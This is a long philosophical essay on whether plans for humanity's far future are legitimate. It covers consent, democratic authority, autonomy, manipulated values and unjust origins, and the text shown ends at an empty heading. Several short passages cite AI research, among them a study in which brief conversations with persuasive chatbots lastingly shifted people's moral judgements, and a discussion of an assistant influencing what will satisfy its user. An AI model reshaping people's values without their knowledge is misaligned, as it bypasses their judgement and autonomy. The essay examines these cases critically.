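A fair procedure may still matter a great deal. Goldstein and Salib cite a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet about majority decisions between two options, one of which is better. If 101 people judge independently, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 people, it will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each person has only a 45 per cent chance, perhaps because of a widespread prejudice, a majority of 101 will be right about 16 per cent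 of the time, and adding voters makes the majority even less likely to be right. Both votes are equally fair, so fairness cannot be what makes the first one reliable.

Goldstein and Salib expect this argument for democracy to weaken in the far future, when individuals may be able to predict results accurately by themselves. They put more weight on democracy's ability to correct mistakes, because voters need only notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge. That argument is strong when the problem is unemployment or a failed war, but much weaker when it is a mistake that nobody can reverse, or one that nobody can detect, such as the alteration in C.

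A supporter of process can reply that no one has direct access to the outside standard. A judge cannot skip the trial and look up whether the defendant is guilty. Similarly, a person who is unsure what makes a future good may have no better guide than a long and open discussion. Planners therefore have a good reason to keep to a process even if they value it only as a means. This argument is weaker against a planner who claims to know the answer already. Her claim may be arrogant, but if it is correct, the argument gives her no reason to wait for the discussion.

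Alternatively, the procedure could settle only what the outside standard leaves open. Suppose two plans would each produce a total welfare of 26, one by building ten towns and the other by building a single city. Welfare gives no reason to prefer either. If people vote for the towns, then quite plausibly the towns become the right choice because people chose them. How much a vote can settle depends on the standard. A standard that adds up welfare leaves only exact ties to the voters, while one that requires only that everybody have enough leaves them a great deal. A vote does not make D as good as A on either standard.

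### Procedures limited by rights

Constitutions often combine the two approaches. People decide most things by voting, but an ordinary majority can't take away certain rights. Goldstein and Salib cite the United States Bill of Rights as an example, and think the future will need more such limits. If AI systems had one vote each and were cheap to produce, whoever could afford the most computing power could buy an election. Counting every vote equally is fair only if nobody can manufacture voters, so the rules about who may vote have to be harder to change than ordinary laws.

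Such limits can also protect people who have no vote yet. Schmidt describes a ruling in which the German Constitutional Court rejected the government's climate legislation because it left too much of the emissions cuts to later years. The court held that the constitution protects freedom over time, so one generation's majority may not use up the freedom of the next.

Rights avoid part of the dilemma because they can rule out some steps without ranking everything that remains. C's rulers violate people's rights even if C would be a wonderful place to live, and voters may choose freely among the plans that violate nobody's rights. But rights of this kind need not exclude D, since its first voters may all have agreed to the plan. One could add a right not to be left destitute, which D would violate in its last period. That right, however, is a minimum standard of welfare that applies no matter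 how the destitution came about. Each time someone adds a right to exclude another terrible result, the judgment depends more on the outside standard and less on the vote.

The limits also raise the question of who may change them over long periods. They offer little protection if any majority can change them, but if nobody can, people must live for centuries under a rule that only the first generation adopted. The German constitution's "eternity clause", for example, puts some of its principles beyond amendment. Goldstein and Salib suggest that all parties should prefer fixed rules where cheating could destroy democracy's benefits for everyone. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what people would agree to, and Rawls explained that under a pure procedure, an agreement people could have made does not replace one they did make.

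### Fairness with some tendency to be right

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, observe that pure proceduralists about democracy are rare. Most defenders of democracy value it both for itself and for its effects. The philosopher David Estlund combines the two in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He argues that fairness cannot fully explain why democratic decisions bind people, because tossing a coin is also fair. If the people of D had tossed a coin between their plan and A's, each side would have had an equal chance. Anyone who thinks that a vote after open discussion has more authority than a coin toss must expect the vote to do better than chance.

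Estlund also denies that knowing what society should do entitles an expert to give the orders. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". In his view, political power needs a justification that is acceptable to every qualified (roughly, every reasonable) point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Democratic decisions have authority, he argues, because the procedure that produces them is acceptable in this way and tends to make better decisions than chance would. A particular decision can then bind people even though it is mistaken, as a jury's verdict binds a prison officer who thinks the jury was wrong.

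This view explains why C's rulers were not entitled to act on their knowledge, even if they were right about which desires would make people's lives go best. Other people could reasonably have refused to trust them, which comparisons of welfare do not take into account. The view also makes sense of D. Its voters' decision was a disaster, but it may still have had authority if they used a procedure with a good record.

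Estlund judges whether a decision is good by a standard outside the procedure, and uses the procedure to settle who may decide. By the bypass test, a correct decision would still be correct if a dictator made it, although he would have no authority to impose it. By the acceptance test, people should often comply with a democratic result, but they need not call it good. His theory therefore supports a historical view of authority without making the goodness of a future depend on a vote.

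The theory is hard to apply to long periods because people need evidence that a procedure does better than chance. Estlund mentions disasters such as war and famine, which everyone has reason to avoid, and a society can check how often its procedure has led to them. But that record covers known dangers over decades or perhaps a few centuries, and it provides little evidence about choices no one has faced before, such as whether to redesign human desires. A procedure can also become worse without any change in its rules. If the voters' chance of being right falls from 55 to 45 per cent over several generations, their elections will look the same, but on Estlund's view their decisions will have lost part of what gave them authority.

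Schmidt and Barrett report a further challenge from John Halstead, who argues that nearly all major theories of democracy imply *high-stakes instrumentalism*, the view that when enough is at stake, people should use whatever procedure gives the best results. Choices about humanity's whole future always have high stakes, so fairness might never matter in the most important cases. Estlund's point about experts still partly applies, because somebody has to judge that the stakes are high enough and that another procedure would do better, and other people can reasonably dispute both judgements.

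### Planning for humanity without its permission

A similar objection applies to the people who write about these plans. *Longtermists* hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, discusses MacAskill's claim that if some set of values is going to become permanent, "we" should push for open-minded and exploratory ones. Schliesser grants that MacAskill means well and proposes nothing illegal, but complains that MacAskill, or the movement he is shaping, presumes to act as humanity's "(partial) legislator" without authority or consent from the living, let alone from future people. Schliesser also thinks it is very bad to implicate a person in ends that violate her conscience, and he suspects that MacAskill will promote such ends, citing MacAskill's views on human enhancement.

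One reply is that recommending something is not legislating. Anybody may publish a book about which values should guide the future, and readers may reject it. Schliesser himself mentions Benjamin Lay, the Quaker campaigner against slavery and one of MacAskill's main examples of a successful moral reformer. Lay neither had nor needed permission from the slaveholders he denounced. This reply is convincing for books and arguments, but it does not cover everything longtermists do. Schmidt and Barrett note that longtermism has led to philanthropy that moves millions of dollars each year, and the people whose future it is meant to improve cannot vote on how donors spend the money.

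Longtermists can also say that they want to leave the important choices to later people, which is the purpose of viatopia. Schliesser anticipates this reply and argues that promoting open-minded values is different from accepting deep moral disagreement, which would mean tolerating people who are closed-minded and unwilling to take moral risks. He is right that a community that hopes to hand down its faith unchanged will not regard endless exploration as neutral, but the same community might object just as strongly to any arrangement that required it to tolerate its neighbours.

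Some longtermist policies might win ordinary political approval. Schmidt and Barrett list the usual standards for whether a government's actions are legitimate, such as the consent of the governed or a fair democratic procedure, and admit that many policies longtermists favour would not meet these standards at present. But measures against extinction also protect people now alive, who have their own reasons to support them. Schmidt and Barrett also cite survey evidence from Eric Martinez and Christoph Winter that most legal professionals and laypeople think the law should protect future people much more than it does. Someone who supports that general aim may still reject a particular plan, especially one that restricts her own life.

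A bolder reply is that a good enough cause gives a state the authority to pursue it. Schmidt and Barrett are sceptical, noting that many theorists think a state can lose legitimacy by acting very badly, but few think it can gain legitimacy by doing enough good. They add that a government that declared a permanent emergency for the sake of the future would create the danger of lasting tyranny that longtermists fear.

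The hardest part of the complaint concerns people who do not exist yet, because they cannot authorise anyone. Every government has this problem, including those that never think about the future. Schmidt and Barrett describe Tyler John's argument that whatever makes rulers answerable to their present subjects, such as coercion, also makes them answerable to later generations. If so, a state that ignores future people has no more permission from them than a longtermist has. Ludvig Beckman disagrees, arguing that present governments do not rule future people, who can repeal any law they inherit. His answer is persuasive for an income tax, but it fails for extinction and hardly works for the alteration in C, since the people who would have to reverse that alteration are the people it changed. Planners without authority can therefore defend a measure much more easily if later people will be able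 to undo it.

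## Consent, and approval produced by conditioning

Planners need less authority for a change that later people can undo, but they still need some. The most familiar source of authority over a person's life is her own consent. A surgeon may operate on a patient who agrees, but the same operation without her consent is an assault. Her consent is a *waiver* of her claim that others leave her body alone, and it covers only this one purpose. She cannot waive anyone else's claim. This hardly matters for surgery, but a change to society affects many people, and most of them may not be alive when it begins.

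### Whose consent

Suppose everyone in a society lives to exactly 80, births balance deaths, and the society begins a change that will take 60 years. Everyone aged 18 or over votes for it. These adults make up 77.5 per cent of the population, a larger share than has supported almost any government. When the change is complete, the youngest surviving voters are 78, and voters make up 2.5 per cent of the population. Everyone else was under 18 at the time of the vote or not yet born.

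People alive before the change know the old way of life, and the new one has not yet affected their judgement, so there is good reason to take their refusal seriously. But they can only guess what the new life will be like. People who live through the change are better informed and may still be able to stop it. However, if the change alters their values, its early stages may have influenced their approval of the later ones. Glover (1984), in *What Sort of People Should There Be?*, warns that a society might gradually adopt techniques for altering people, each with a definite benefit such as less crime, and move "by easy stages" to a world that nobody would have chosen if they had seen it whole. People who come afterwards know the result best, but they cannot prevent it, and they may like it only because it formed them.

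None of these groups can consent for the others. The best a society can hope for is probably that each generation agrees to the part of the change it lives through and leaves the next generation able to refuse the rest. Future A may be like this. But even in A, children are born into arrangements that others chose, and somebody has to decide for them until they can decide for themselves.

### Actual, hypothetical and retrospective consent

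*Actual consent* is agreement that people really give, knowing what they are agreeing to and able to say no. It can establish that they have no complaint about being treated that way, but not that the treatment was good for them, since people knowingly agree to things that ruin them. It also does not bind anyone who was not asked.

*Hypothetical consent* is agreement that people would have given if asked. A doctor may operate on an unconscious accident victim because the victim would probably agree, and the doctor may rely on this guess because nobody can ask her. C's rulers do not have that excuse, because they could have asked. They had little reason for secrecy if people would have agreed, unless the alteration worked only on people who did not know about it. If people would have refused, the rulers did not have even hypothetical consent.

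Much also depends on whom we imagine agreeing. If a woman refuses a medicine because she wrongly believes it is poisonous, it seems reasonable to ask what she would want if she knew the facts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses this approach as a way for AI systems to serve people whose preferences rest on mistakes, and argues that it avoids the harder questions about people whose values really change. But in C, no missing fact would settle whether the people of the first period should become people with different desires. If we imagine them already having the new desires, they will agree, but then we have consulted only the people the rulers wanted to create.

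*Retrospective consent* is approval after the event. A woman may be glad that her parents made her learn to swim at six, even though she hated it then. Her gratitude is evidence that the lessons did her good, and she can decide not to hold them against her parents. But her gratitude does not mean that she consented at six, and her parents could not have relied on permission she gave twenty years later.

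Earlier and later wishes can also conflict. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. If the assistant obeys, it frustrates her later wishes, but if it aims only to satisfy her later, it has a reason to influence what will satisfy her. The paper examines eight ways of deciding whose preferences count, and observes that people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a unified theory. That observation is more reassuring about friends and doctors, who can talk to the person they are helping, than about a government planning for people a century away.

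### People who would not otherwise exist

The non-identity problem, which made it hard for a child born among Chamberlain's heirs to say she was worse off, also affects later people who complain about how their society came about. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argues that the problem arises because each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so her parents would have had a different child if they had conceived a few months later. A century or two after a society adopts a large policy, there may be nobody alive who would have existed without it.

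In the case Parfit called Depletion, a community uses up certain resources instead of conserving them, and its distant descendants have a lower quality of life as a result. If the community had conserved the resources, different people would have lived, and they would have been better off. So if the actual descendants' lives are worth living, depletion has not made any of them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that the problem arises when we combine these facts with the *person-affecting intuition* that what is bad must be bad for someone. It then seems to follow that depletion was not bad.

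This problem arises only when an act affects who will exist; distance in time is not enough to cause it. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit describes a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later, radiation leaks from it, killing and injuring thousands of people. Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born if the technician had checked the tank, so the failure to check it made the victims worse off.

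In future B, a farmer whom the conquerors robbed existed before the conquest, so he can complain that it made him worse off. An adult whose desires C's rulers altered can make the same complaint about the alteration. But people with altered desires will often choose different partners, so someone born in C's last period probably would not have existed without the alteration. She cannot complain that the rulers made her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

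Parfit suggested that people in this position might be glad of the choice that led to their existence, and might therefore waive any complaint about it. But being glad to exist does not seem to be enough to waive a complaint about that choice. As Glover notes, many people have parents or grandparents who would not have met but for a world war. They may be very glad to be alive without approving of the war, and they certainly did not authorise it. Some complaints also do not depend on a comparison with another life the person could have had. A woman in C can object that her rulers left a false record to deceive her, or that they built a society in which she cannot revise the desires it gave her, even if she would otherwise never have existed.

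Another response is to reject the person-affecting intuition and say that a future can be worse without being worse for anyone. Glover takes this view, because a purely person-affecting morality would give distant generations little or no claim on us. The view explains what is wrong with Depletion, since the people in that future live worse than the different people who would have lived instead. But it does not help us rank C below A, because people live equally well in both.

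### When everyone approves

Suppose a pollster asks people in the last period of A and of C whether they approve of their society and of the sort of people they have become. Everybody in both futures says yes, but in C they say yes because of what the rulers did to them.

Glover calls this possibility "utopian adjustment". If someone objects that the inhabitants of a planned utopia will not share the planner's tastes, the planner can reply that he will design inhabitants who do. If the objection is that they will lose control over what sort of people they are, he can design them not to mind. Glover finds this reply alarming because it would answer any objection to anything. A planner could defend slavery by creating people who liked being slaves. The same worry lay behind Nozick's ban on implanted wants.

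Glover proposes a *symmetry test* for using people's approval as evidence without being misled by it. If people who have experienced two ways of life prefer the same one, whichever they now live in, that is evidence that it is better. To compare Switzerland with Austria, one would ask people who have emigrated in each direction. If most people in both groups preferred Switzerland, nostalgia or the habit of making the best of things would not easily explain the result. But Glover accepts that the test can never count decisively against a world that adjusts people to prefer it. In C, the only people who have experienced both conditions are those who remember the first period, and the rulers have altered them too.

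*Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies the point to AI systems designed to satisfy the preferences people express. Knowing that a system satisfies those preferences doesn't tell us whether it respects people's agency or gets them to agree by shaping what they want.

### Structural and historical theories of autonomy

*Autonomy* means governing oneself, and philosophers disagree about whether people like those in C have it. On a *structural* theory, a person's autonomy depends on how her desires fit together now. Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account in 1971. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move one to act. A smoker who wants to act on her concern for health, but lights a cigarette anyway, acts against her own will. If she is content to act on her craving, she has the will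 she wants. Frankfurt's conditions do not refer to the origin of either desire.

The people of C do what they want and want to be moved by the desires they have, so on this view they govern themselves as fully as the people of A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accepting such results as biting "a fairly large bullet", but there are reasons to accept them. A man who discovers that his love of sailing began with an advertisement does not stop loving sailing, and it would be odd to tell him that the love is not his. A structural theory also makes it harder to dismiss opponents' convictions by explaining where they came from, as people have long done.

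*Historical* theories hold that the way a person acquired her desires also matters. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's preference is *adaptive*, because being unable to reach the grapes has caused him to stop wanting them, without his noticing or intending it. Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from *character planning*, in which a person deliberately trains herself to want what she can have, as a nun does when she chooses a life of poverty and schools herself to enjoy it.

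Adaptive preferences can form without a manipulator, so the idea may apply better to B than to C. People who cannot remove their conquerors may gradually stop wanting to. A measure of welfare that counts satisfied desires would then show an improvement even if nothing else had changed. One way to test for this would be to give people the power to remove their conquerors. If they then wanted to do so, their earlier contentment was weak evidence that they were no worse off under conquest.

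John Christman made history part of the definition of autonomy. His *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) starts from the idea that when we judge a person's welfare or political freedom, we presuppose that her values are in some sense her own, although nobody is entirely self-made. Christman's first condition for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that she did not resist the desire's development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted it if she had. Two further conditions are that nothing inhibited her reflection, and that her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. Quante's *Autonomous by default* (2012) calls this historical component a crucial advance on Frankfurt's account.

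### Ann and Beth

The best-known argument for a historical theory is a story from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995), which Matheson (2018), in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*, retells. It can be set out in steps:

1. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because of what she values.
2. Beth is equally talented but finds other pursuits more fulfilling, and does only as much academic work as she must.
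3. Their dean wants Beth to produce more. He has psychologists study Ann, and they conclude that her hierarchy of values explains her industry.
4. Neuroscientists implant the same hierarchy in Beth and erase all her competing values.
5. Beth becomes Ann's psychological twin in the relevant respects. On critical reflection, both women fully support their way of life.
6. Anyone who judges autonomy by present structure alone must therefore say the same about both.
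7. But Ann governs herself, and Beth, at least at first, does not.
8. So autonomy does not depend on present structure alone.

The argument depends on step 7. A defender of Frankfurt can reject that step and say that the dean wronged the old Beth terribly, but that the new Beth is as autonomous as Ann. This reply has some force because it acknowledges that the dean wronged her. Yet if Beth resigned from her orchestra the next morning, most people would hesitate to call that her own decision.

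Mele's explanation is that the neuroscientists *bypassed* Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* lists these as capacities to assess, endorse and sustain one's values. Beth still has these capacities after the operation, but she did not use them to acquire the values by which she now assesses everything.

An adult in C closely resembles Beth. Someone in A's third period may have exactly the same desires as someone in C's, but the person in A reached them through discussion, as Ann might have, while the person in C acquired them as Beth did. The slow pace of the alteration makes little difference. If the dean had spread Beth's alteration over five years, Beth might have mistaken each stage for growing up, but the neuroscientists would still have bypassed her judgement.

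Two groups in C differ from Beth. The rulers altered themselves last and knew what they were doing, so their own alteration was closer to character planning than to brainwashing, and they are the only people in C who consented. People born later had no earlier values for anyone to erase. Glover argues that giving someone a tendency to have certain desires at the very start of life does not override her autonomy, because she has not yet desired or decided anything. Ann and Beth's story therefore gives a strong reason to think that C's rulers violated the autonomy of the first generation, but a much weaker reason to think that they violated the autonomy of the third.

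It is also unclear why Beth seems unfree. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* describes a dispute over whether she seems unfree because she lacks ultimate control or because her capacities have been damaged. If the damage is the reason, careful rulers could condition people without causing it. But if the reason is her lack of ultimate control, perhaps nobody is free, because nobody has ultimate control over what formed them.

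Matheson raises two objections to the alternative view that Beth is unfree because other people secretly controlled her. A rule against covert control seems invented to get the right answer, and a person may seem to have just as little responsibility for her actions when a force with no intentions has changed her. If a fever, rather than the dean, had given Beth the same values overnight, nobody would have wronged her, but she would have had no more part in acquiring them.

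### Nobody consents to an upbringing

Everyone acquires her first values from parents, teachers and neighbours before she can judge them. Suppose a value is her own only if she chose it in light of values that were already her own. Then her first values fail the test, and so does every later value that rests on them. Nozick's theory of holdings has a similar problem with unjust starting points, but this one is worse, because some land may have an innocent history, whereas no adult chose her first values. A test that rejects C for this reason must also reject A.

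Glover points out that parents influence their children even if they intervene as little as possible, and that a realistic belief in autonomy means letting children make more of their own decisions as they grow. A child needs some values before she can make those decisions.

Most historical theorists reply with a negative test, on which a person need not have chosen her values as long as nothing of the wrong kind explains why she has them. Her first values then count as her own by default. But ordinary influences also bypass judgement, and even Mele's followers do not think that bypassing always removes responsibility. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* gives Mele's example of Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months and still wants one several times a day. If somebody secretly made one of these desires slightly stronger, Carl could still refuse the snack, and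 if he gave in, he would be like any ordinary man with a craving. Historical theorists therefore need an account of which influences are of the wrong kind.

### Marks of acceptable formation

One proposal is that a change in values is more acceptable if it comes from *openness to reasons*, that is, if people change because they see something they had missed. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which is partly about how AI systems should represent human values, suggests that one value may improve on another if it corrects an error or omission that the person holding the values would recognize. A man who values loyalty to his friends may come to value honesty with them after his silence lets one of them walk into a bad marriage. He can explain the change by what he already cared about. But people also acquire values by falling in love or by living near mountains, and it would be harsh to condemn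 these changes because nobody argued for them.

A conversation can also change people's views by means other than reasons. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which brief conversations with persuasive chatbots led participants to judge certain acts more or less wrong, and the changes lasted. Good arguments or skilful pressure could produce lasting change, so one would have to know what the chatbots said and how the participants took it to tell which was responsible.

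Another mark is the ability to revise. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the philosopher Nora Ammann argues that values can change legitimately or illegitimately. In her usage, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, not on whether the new values are good. She connects it with self-determination and the ability to slow, stop or redirect the change. In one of her examples, a man suspects that he is missing something in jazz, listens attentively for weeks, and comes to love it. He could have given up at any time, unlike a woman who acquires the same love of jazz from a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion.

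This mark explains a case that consent alone does not. Glover imagines a community that unanimously adopts a machine to monitor and alter everyone's desires to make them happier. The members write its instructions together, so none of them rules the others, and nothing is secret. Glover still objects that they would be giving up "self-creation", by which he means gradually shaping what sort of person one becomes, and might never move beyond their present outlook. They chose the machine freely, but it may remove any later wish to switch it off. But people sometimes have good reason to make a change they cannot stop halfway, and a person who takes a lifelong vow does not obviously betray herself.

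*Absence of concealment* is easier to apply. C fails it completely. Parents hide many things from their children, but they rarely hide that they are raising them, and a grown child can ask what they were trying to do. Openness is not enough, since a dictator may be frank about the purpose of his schools, but a manipulator who has to disclose his methods gives people a chance to resist them.

The remaining mark is Christman's, that a person would not resist once she knew how she came by a value. If the old Beth had known about the operation beforehand, she would presumably have fled. C's first generation would probably have resisted too. We can only tell people born later the truth and ask what they think, and their answer may be weak evidence if the rulers have removed their capacity for indignation. Christman's requirement that nothing inhibits reflection is meant to deal with this, but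 applying it requires knowing what uninhibited reflection would be like in people whose reflection has always been inhibited. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* also considers the worry that such requirements demand more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

Feelings of authenticity are no more reliable a guide. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, uses practical rules to tell moral learning from distorted judgement. It counts a changed opinion as genuine learning if the user has reflected on the AI's perspective, thoughtfully integrated it, and feels that the new view authentically represents her values. These rules are sensible for interpreting a conversation, but the feeling alone would not help us tell learning from distortion in C, where everyone has it.

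| Mark | Future A | Future C, first generation | Ordinary good upbringing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to reasons | Yes | No | Increasingly, as the child grows |
| Ability to revise | Yes, if dissenters remain free | Doubtful | Usually, by adulthood |
| Absence of concealment | Yes | No | Mostly |
| No resistance once people know the history | Probably | No, if asked before the alteration | Usually |

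The marks resolve much of the objection about upbringing, because an ordinary childhood meets them to a fair degree and secret alteration does not. But they come in degrees and can conflict, and weighing them requires a judgement about what kind of mental life is worth protecting. A historical theory that uses them is also no longer purely historical, since one of them, the ability to revise, is partly a fact about people's present condition.

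### From persons to generations

A society's values can change even if no individual's do. Suppose everyone forms an opinion on some moral question at 20 and keeps it for life, and the adult population consists of four equal age groups. At first, 20 per cent of each group hold a particular view. Among the next four groups to come of age, the shares are 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent. Once the original four groups have died and these have replaced them, support has risen from 20 to 70 per cent without anybody changing their mind. IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, defines *value change* to include both changes within a single life and shifts between generations.

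When a view changes because one generation replaces another, nobody gives up an old opinion, so it makes no sense to ask whether people were open to reasons when they did. One can ask whether the young heard the older view from people who held it, and whether the old had to answer the young. The ability to revise a view depends partly on institutions, such as schools that teach more than one view and laws that a later majority can repeal. Avoiding concealment requires honest records.

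Generations are also unequal in a way that adults usually are not, because parents shape their children's values but children have little influence on the values their parents hold while raising them. An older generation can misuse this position by causing illegitimate changes of value or by preventing legitimate ones. Ammann argues that designers of AI systems should do neither, and the same seems right for parents and governments. A generation that permanently fixed its own outlook in its descendants would take away their power to develop a different one, even though it would not be altering anyone who already had one. Glover recalls the philosopher John Mackie's remark that if the Victorians had had genetic engineering, they would have aimed to make us more pious and patriotic.

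Values formed legitimately may still not be good. Glover describes a contented, autonomous man who wants only to roll stones uphill. Glover thinks the man's life is flawed because his desires are narrow, not because he lacks freedom. A society that narrowed its desires in this way through open discussion would resemble future D, where a fair vote led to ruin.

### Whether drift is better than design

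If deliberately changing people's values is so suspect, letting values drift may seem safer. Imagine a future that matches C in every period's welfare and every desire, but that no rulers planned. People changed because of new kinds of work, new entertainments and chance shifts in fashion. Nobody deceived them, and there is nobody to accuse of causing the change.

Drift, however, does not fit well with the idea of legitimate change. Each step may be permissible, but nobody consents to the whole change or approves it through any procedure. The people of the last period have had as little say in what they became as Beth would have had if a fever had changed her. *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, part of a 2025 exchange about AI and autonomy, argues that changes in people's values that they do not notice can alienate them from their own identity. It also reports the reply of a critic, Aboodi, that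 such shifts are a problem only when manipulation causes them, and that this concern with authenticity is specific to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The second point may be true about who worries, but it does not show that they are wrong to worry. The first is harder to answer, because if no one manipulated people and they can still change their minds, it is not obvious what they have lost.

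People whose values drift may lose something they would have kept if they had noticed in time. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technologies for managing crises, describes how a new technology can change values either through open controversy or by quietly becoming routine. If machines can keep watch without tiring, for instance, institutions may come to expect constant readiness and value anticipatory protection too highly, even if no official decides that people should care more about security. Drift can also be harmful by ordinary standards. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes the economist Robin Hanson's argument that cultures will drift into maladaptation unless there is enough variety and selection among them. This gives a reason to distrust drift, though a way of life can spread successfully without being good.

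Gradual change can also come from learning. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines how people's choices about allocating kidneys vary over time. If a gradual shift comes from people working out what they think, their later choices deserve more weight, but it may instead be noise that a system trained on their choices should ignore. An outside observer may find it hard to tell whether a society is learning or drifting.

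Deliberate attempts to change people's values are not always manipulative. Abolitionists set out to change what other people valued, using pamphlets and speeches that slaveholders could read and answer. An open campaign like this has a declared aim and known authors, so people can argue with it while there is still time. Unplanned drift in values gives people nobody to argue with, but it usually has many sources, none of which has the power to stop people from turning back. Secret design lacks both advantages, since people don't know there is anyone to argue with and the designers may be able to prevent them from turning back.

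People who discover how far their values have drifted can still hold the discussion they missed. They will have to judge their old values by their new ones, because Glover thinks we can examine some of our values only while relying on others, as a sailor rebuilding a boat at sea must leave enough of it in place to stay afloat. But drift does not selectively shield any part of their outlook from examination. In C, by contrast, the rulers may have removed the dispositions, such as suspicion or a taste for independence, that people would need to examine the rest of their outlook.

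## Unjust origins and the passing of time

If the people of future B discovered that a conquest founded their society, they would be in much the same position as most people today. History is full of conquest, theft and slavery, and nobody now alive chose it. Nozick's theory guarantees a just result only when people start from a just situation and take only just steps. If that were the only way to reach a just condition, nobody could reach one from the present. Future A would be tainted too, unless the society of its first period was somehow free of such wrongs.

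The problem gets worse with time. Suppose a plot of land changes hands every 25 years, and one transfer in fifty is unjust. After 2,000 years, the chance that all 80 transfers were just is about 20 per cent. One bad title makes a whole distribution unjust, so if a village has ten such plots with separate histories, its distribution is just only if all ten titles are good, and the chance of that is about one in ten million.

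### Repairing a broken chain

Entitlement theories deal with unjust origins through rectification. As Vallentyne explains, they include special procedures for restoring justice after an unjust step. A society with an unjust past can therefore become just again by completing the right repairs.

To repair an injustice, Nozick starts from the best estimate of what people would have held without it. If their actual holdings don't match, society has to change them. Where this is uncertain, he suggests using expected value. If a family lost a field to thieves, and would otherwise have had an even chance of ending up with 200 or with nothing, it should get 100. His principle may sometimes allow several distributions. In a footnote, he grants that considerations of equality, which he otherwise argues against, may help people choose among them.

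He leaves many questions open, such as what the descendants of wrongdoers owe to the descendants of victims, and how far back rectification must go. Most societies also lack the necessary records, so he considers a rough substitute. Suppose victims of injustice usually end up worse off than they would have been, and the poorest people are the most likely to be victims of serious injustice, or descendants of victims. Then a society might approximate rectification by making its worst-off group as well off as possible.

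This rule resembles Rawls's concern for the worst off, but it depends on a guess about history. If the poorest people in a country were recent immigrants whom nobody there had wronged, the guess would be false and the rule would compensate the wrong people. Nozick says this rule may well be implausible, but he thinks every society needs to find a workable rule for its own history.

He then concedes that until someone has worked out what rectification requires in a particular society, nobody can use his theory to condemn any scheme of transfer payments there, unless it is clear that no past injustice could justify the scheme. He thinks it would go too far to introduce "socialism as the punishment for our sins", but accepts that past injustices might make a more extensive state necessary in the short run. So the theory rules out much less in a real society than in the Chamberlain story, where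 the fans hold their money justly.

### Just histories that never happened

A society has to judge its institutions as well as its holdings. In a passage called "Hypothetical Histories", Nozick asks whether an institutional structure can be just because it could have arisen justly, even though it did not. He calls his answers tentative. The table lists his cases, but the examples are not his.

| Actual history | Possible just history | Example | Judgement of the structure |
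|---|---|---|---|
| Just | Not needed | Villages unite by a treaty that everyone signs | Just |
| Unjust | None | Children inherit their parents' slavery | Unjust |
| Unjust | One close to what happened, where the injustices played no significant role | A town adopts a charter by 900 votes to 100, with 20 forged votes among the 900 | As just as one can expect |
| Unjust | One where everyone consents to the structure and its limits on their rights | Conquerors impose a tax that people could have agreed to | Unjust if any actual person would refuse |
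| Unjust | One that includes consent which earlier people did not give | A province joins a union by force, though it could have joined by treaty | Unjust if some people now would not accept those others' consenting |
| Unjust | One that needs nobody's consent to the structure | Separate courts gradually adopt the same rules | Depends on how good the process would have been |

Inherited slavery has no possible just history because nobody may sell their children into it, but the charter has one because it would have passed by 880 votes to 100 without the forgeries. In the two cases that involve consent, a structure that fails by one imagined history may still count as just by another. In the last case, it matters what sort of people would have carried out the process. If only despicable people would have done so, one's opinion of the result does not improve because they would have violated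 no rights.

This is softer than his view of holdings, since a structure may gain some standing from a history that never happened, while a thief's title cannot. The difference is reasonable because a stolen field has an owner who can take it back, whereas fair courts set up by conquerors may have no earlier owner, and abolishing them could leave everyone without protection.

The consent cases are still very strict, since one person's refusal can be enough to condemn a structure. But a structure that contains only individual rights does not need this consent, because it takes no rights away. Nozick holds that, of two structures with equally unjust histories, the one closer to individual rights is more just. This fits his willingness to keep the minimal framework even if it arose unjustly. Much depends on his list of rights, so someone who thinks people have a right to education or a basic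 income can use the same test and reach quite different conclusions about which institutions may be kept despite unjust origins.

Nozick's Tale of the Slave, which comes just before this passage, also puts more weight on structure than on origins. A slave's brutal master becomes kinder, and later lets his slaves work for wages in the city if they send him three-sevenths of what they earn. The master then lets his 10,000 other slaves vote on how to use everyone's contributions and what to forbid. At first the slave may only argue with them, then he may vote to break a tie, and finally they count his vote with theirs. Nozick asks which change made it no longer the tale of a slave.

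He is criticizing the modern state's power over its citizens. He could make the same complaint if the 10,000 had acquired their powers innocently, and he has just told another story in which people acquire such powers without blatantly violating anyone's rights. A democrat can reply that all the changes together ended the slavery even though no single one did, just as a man can go bald without the loss of any one hair making him bald. Either way, the dispute is mostly about what powers people have over one another at the end, and the master's early brutality does little to settle it.

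### Claims that depend on later choices

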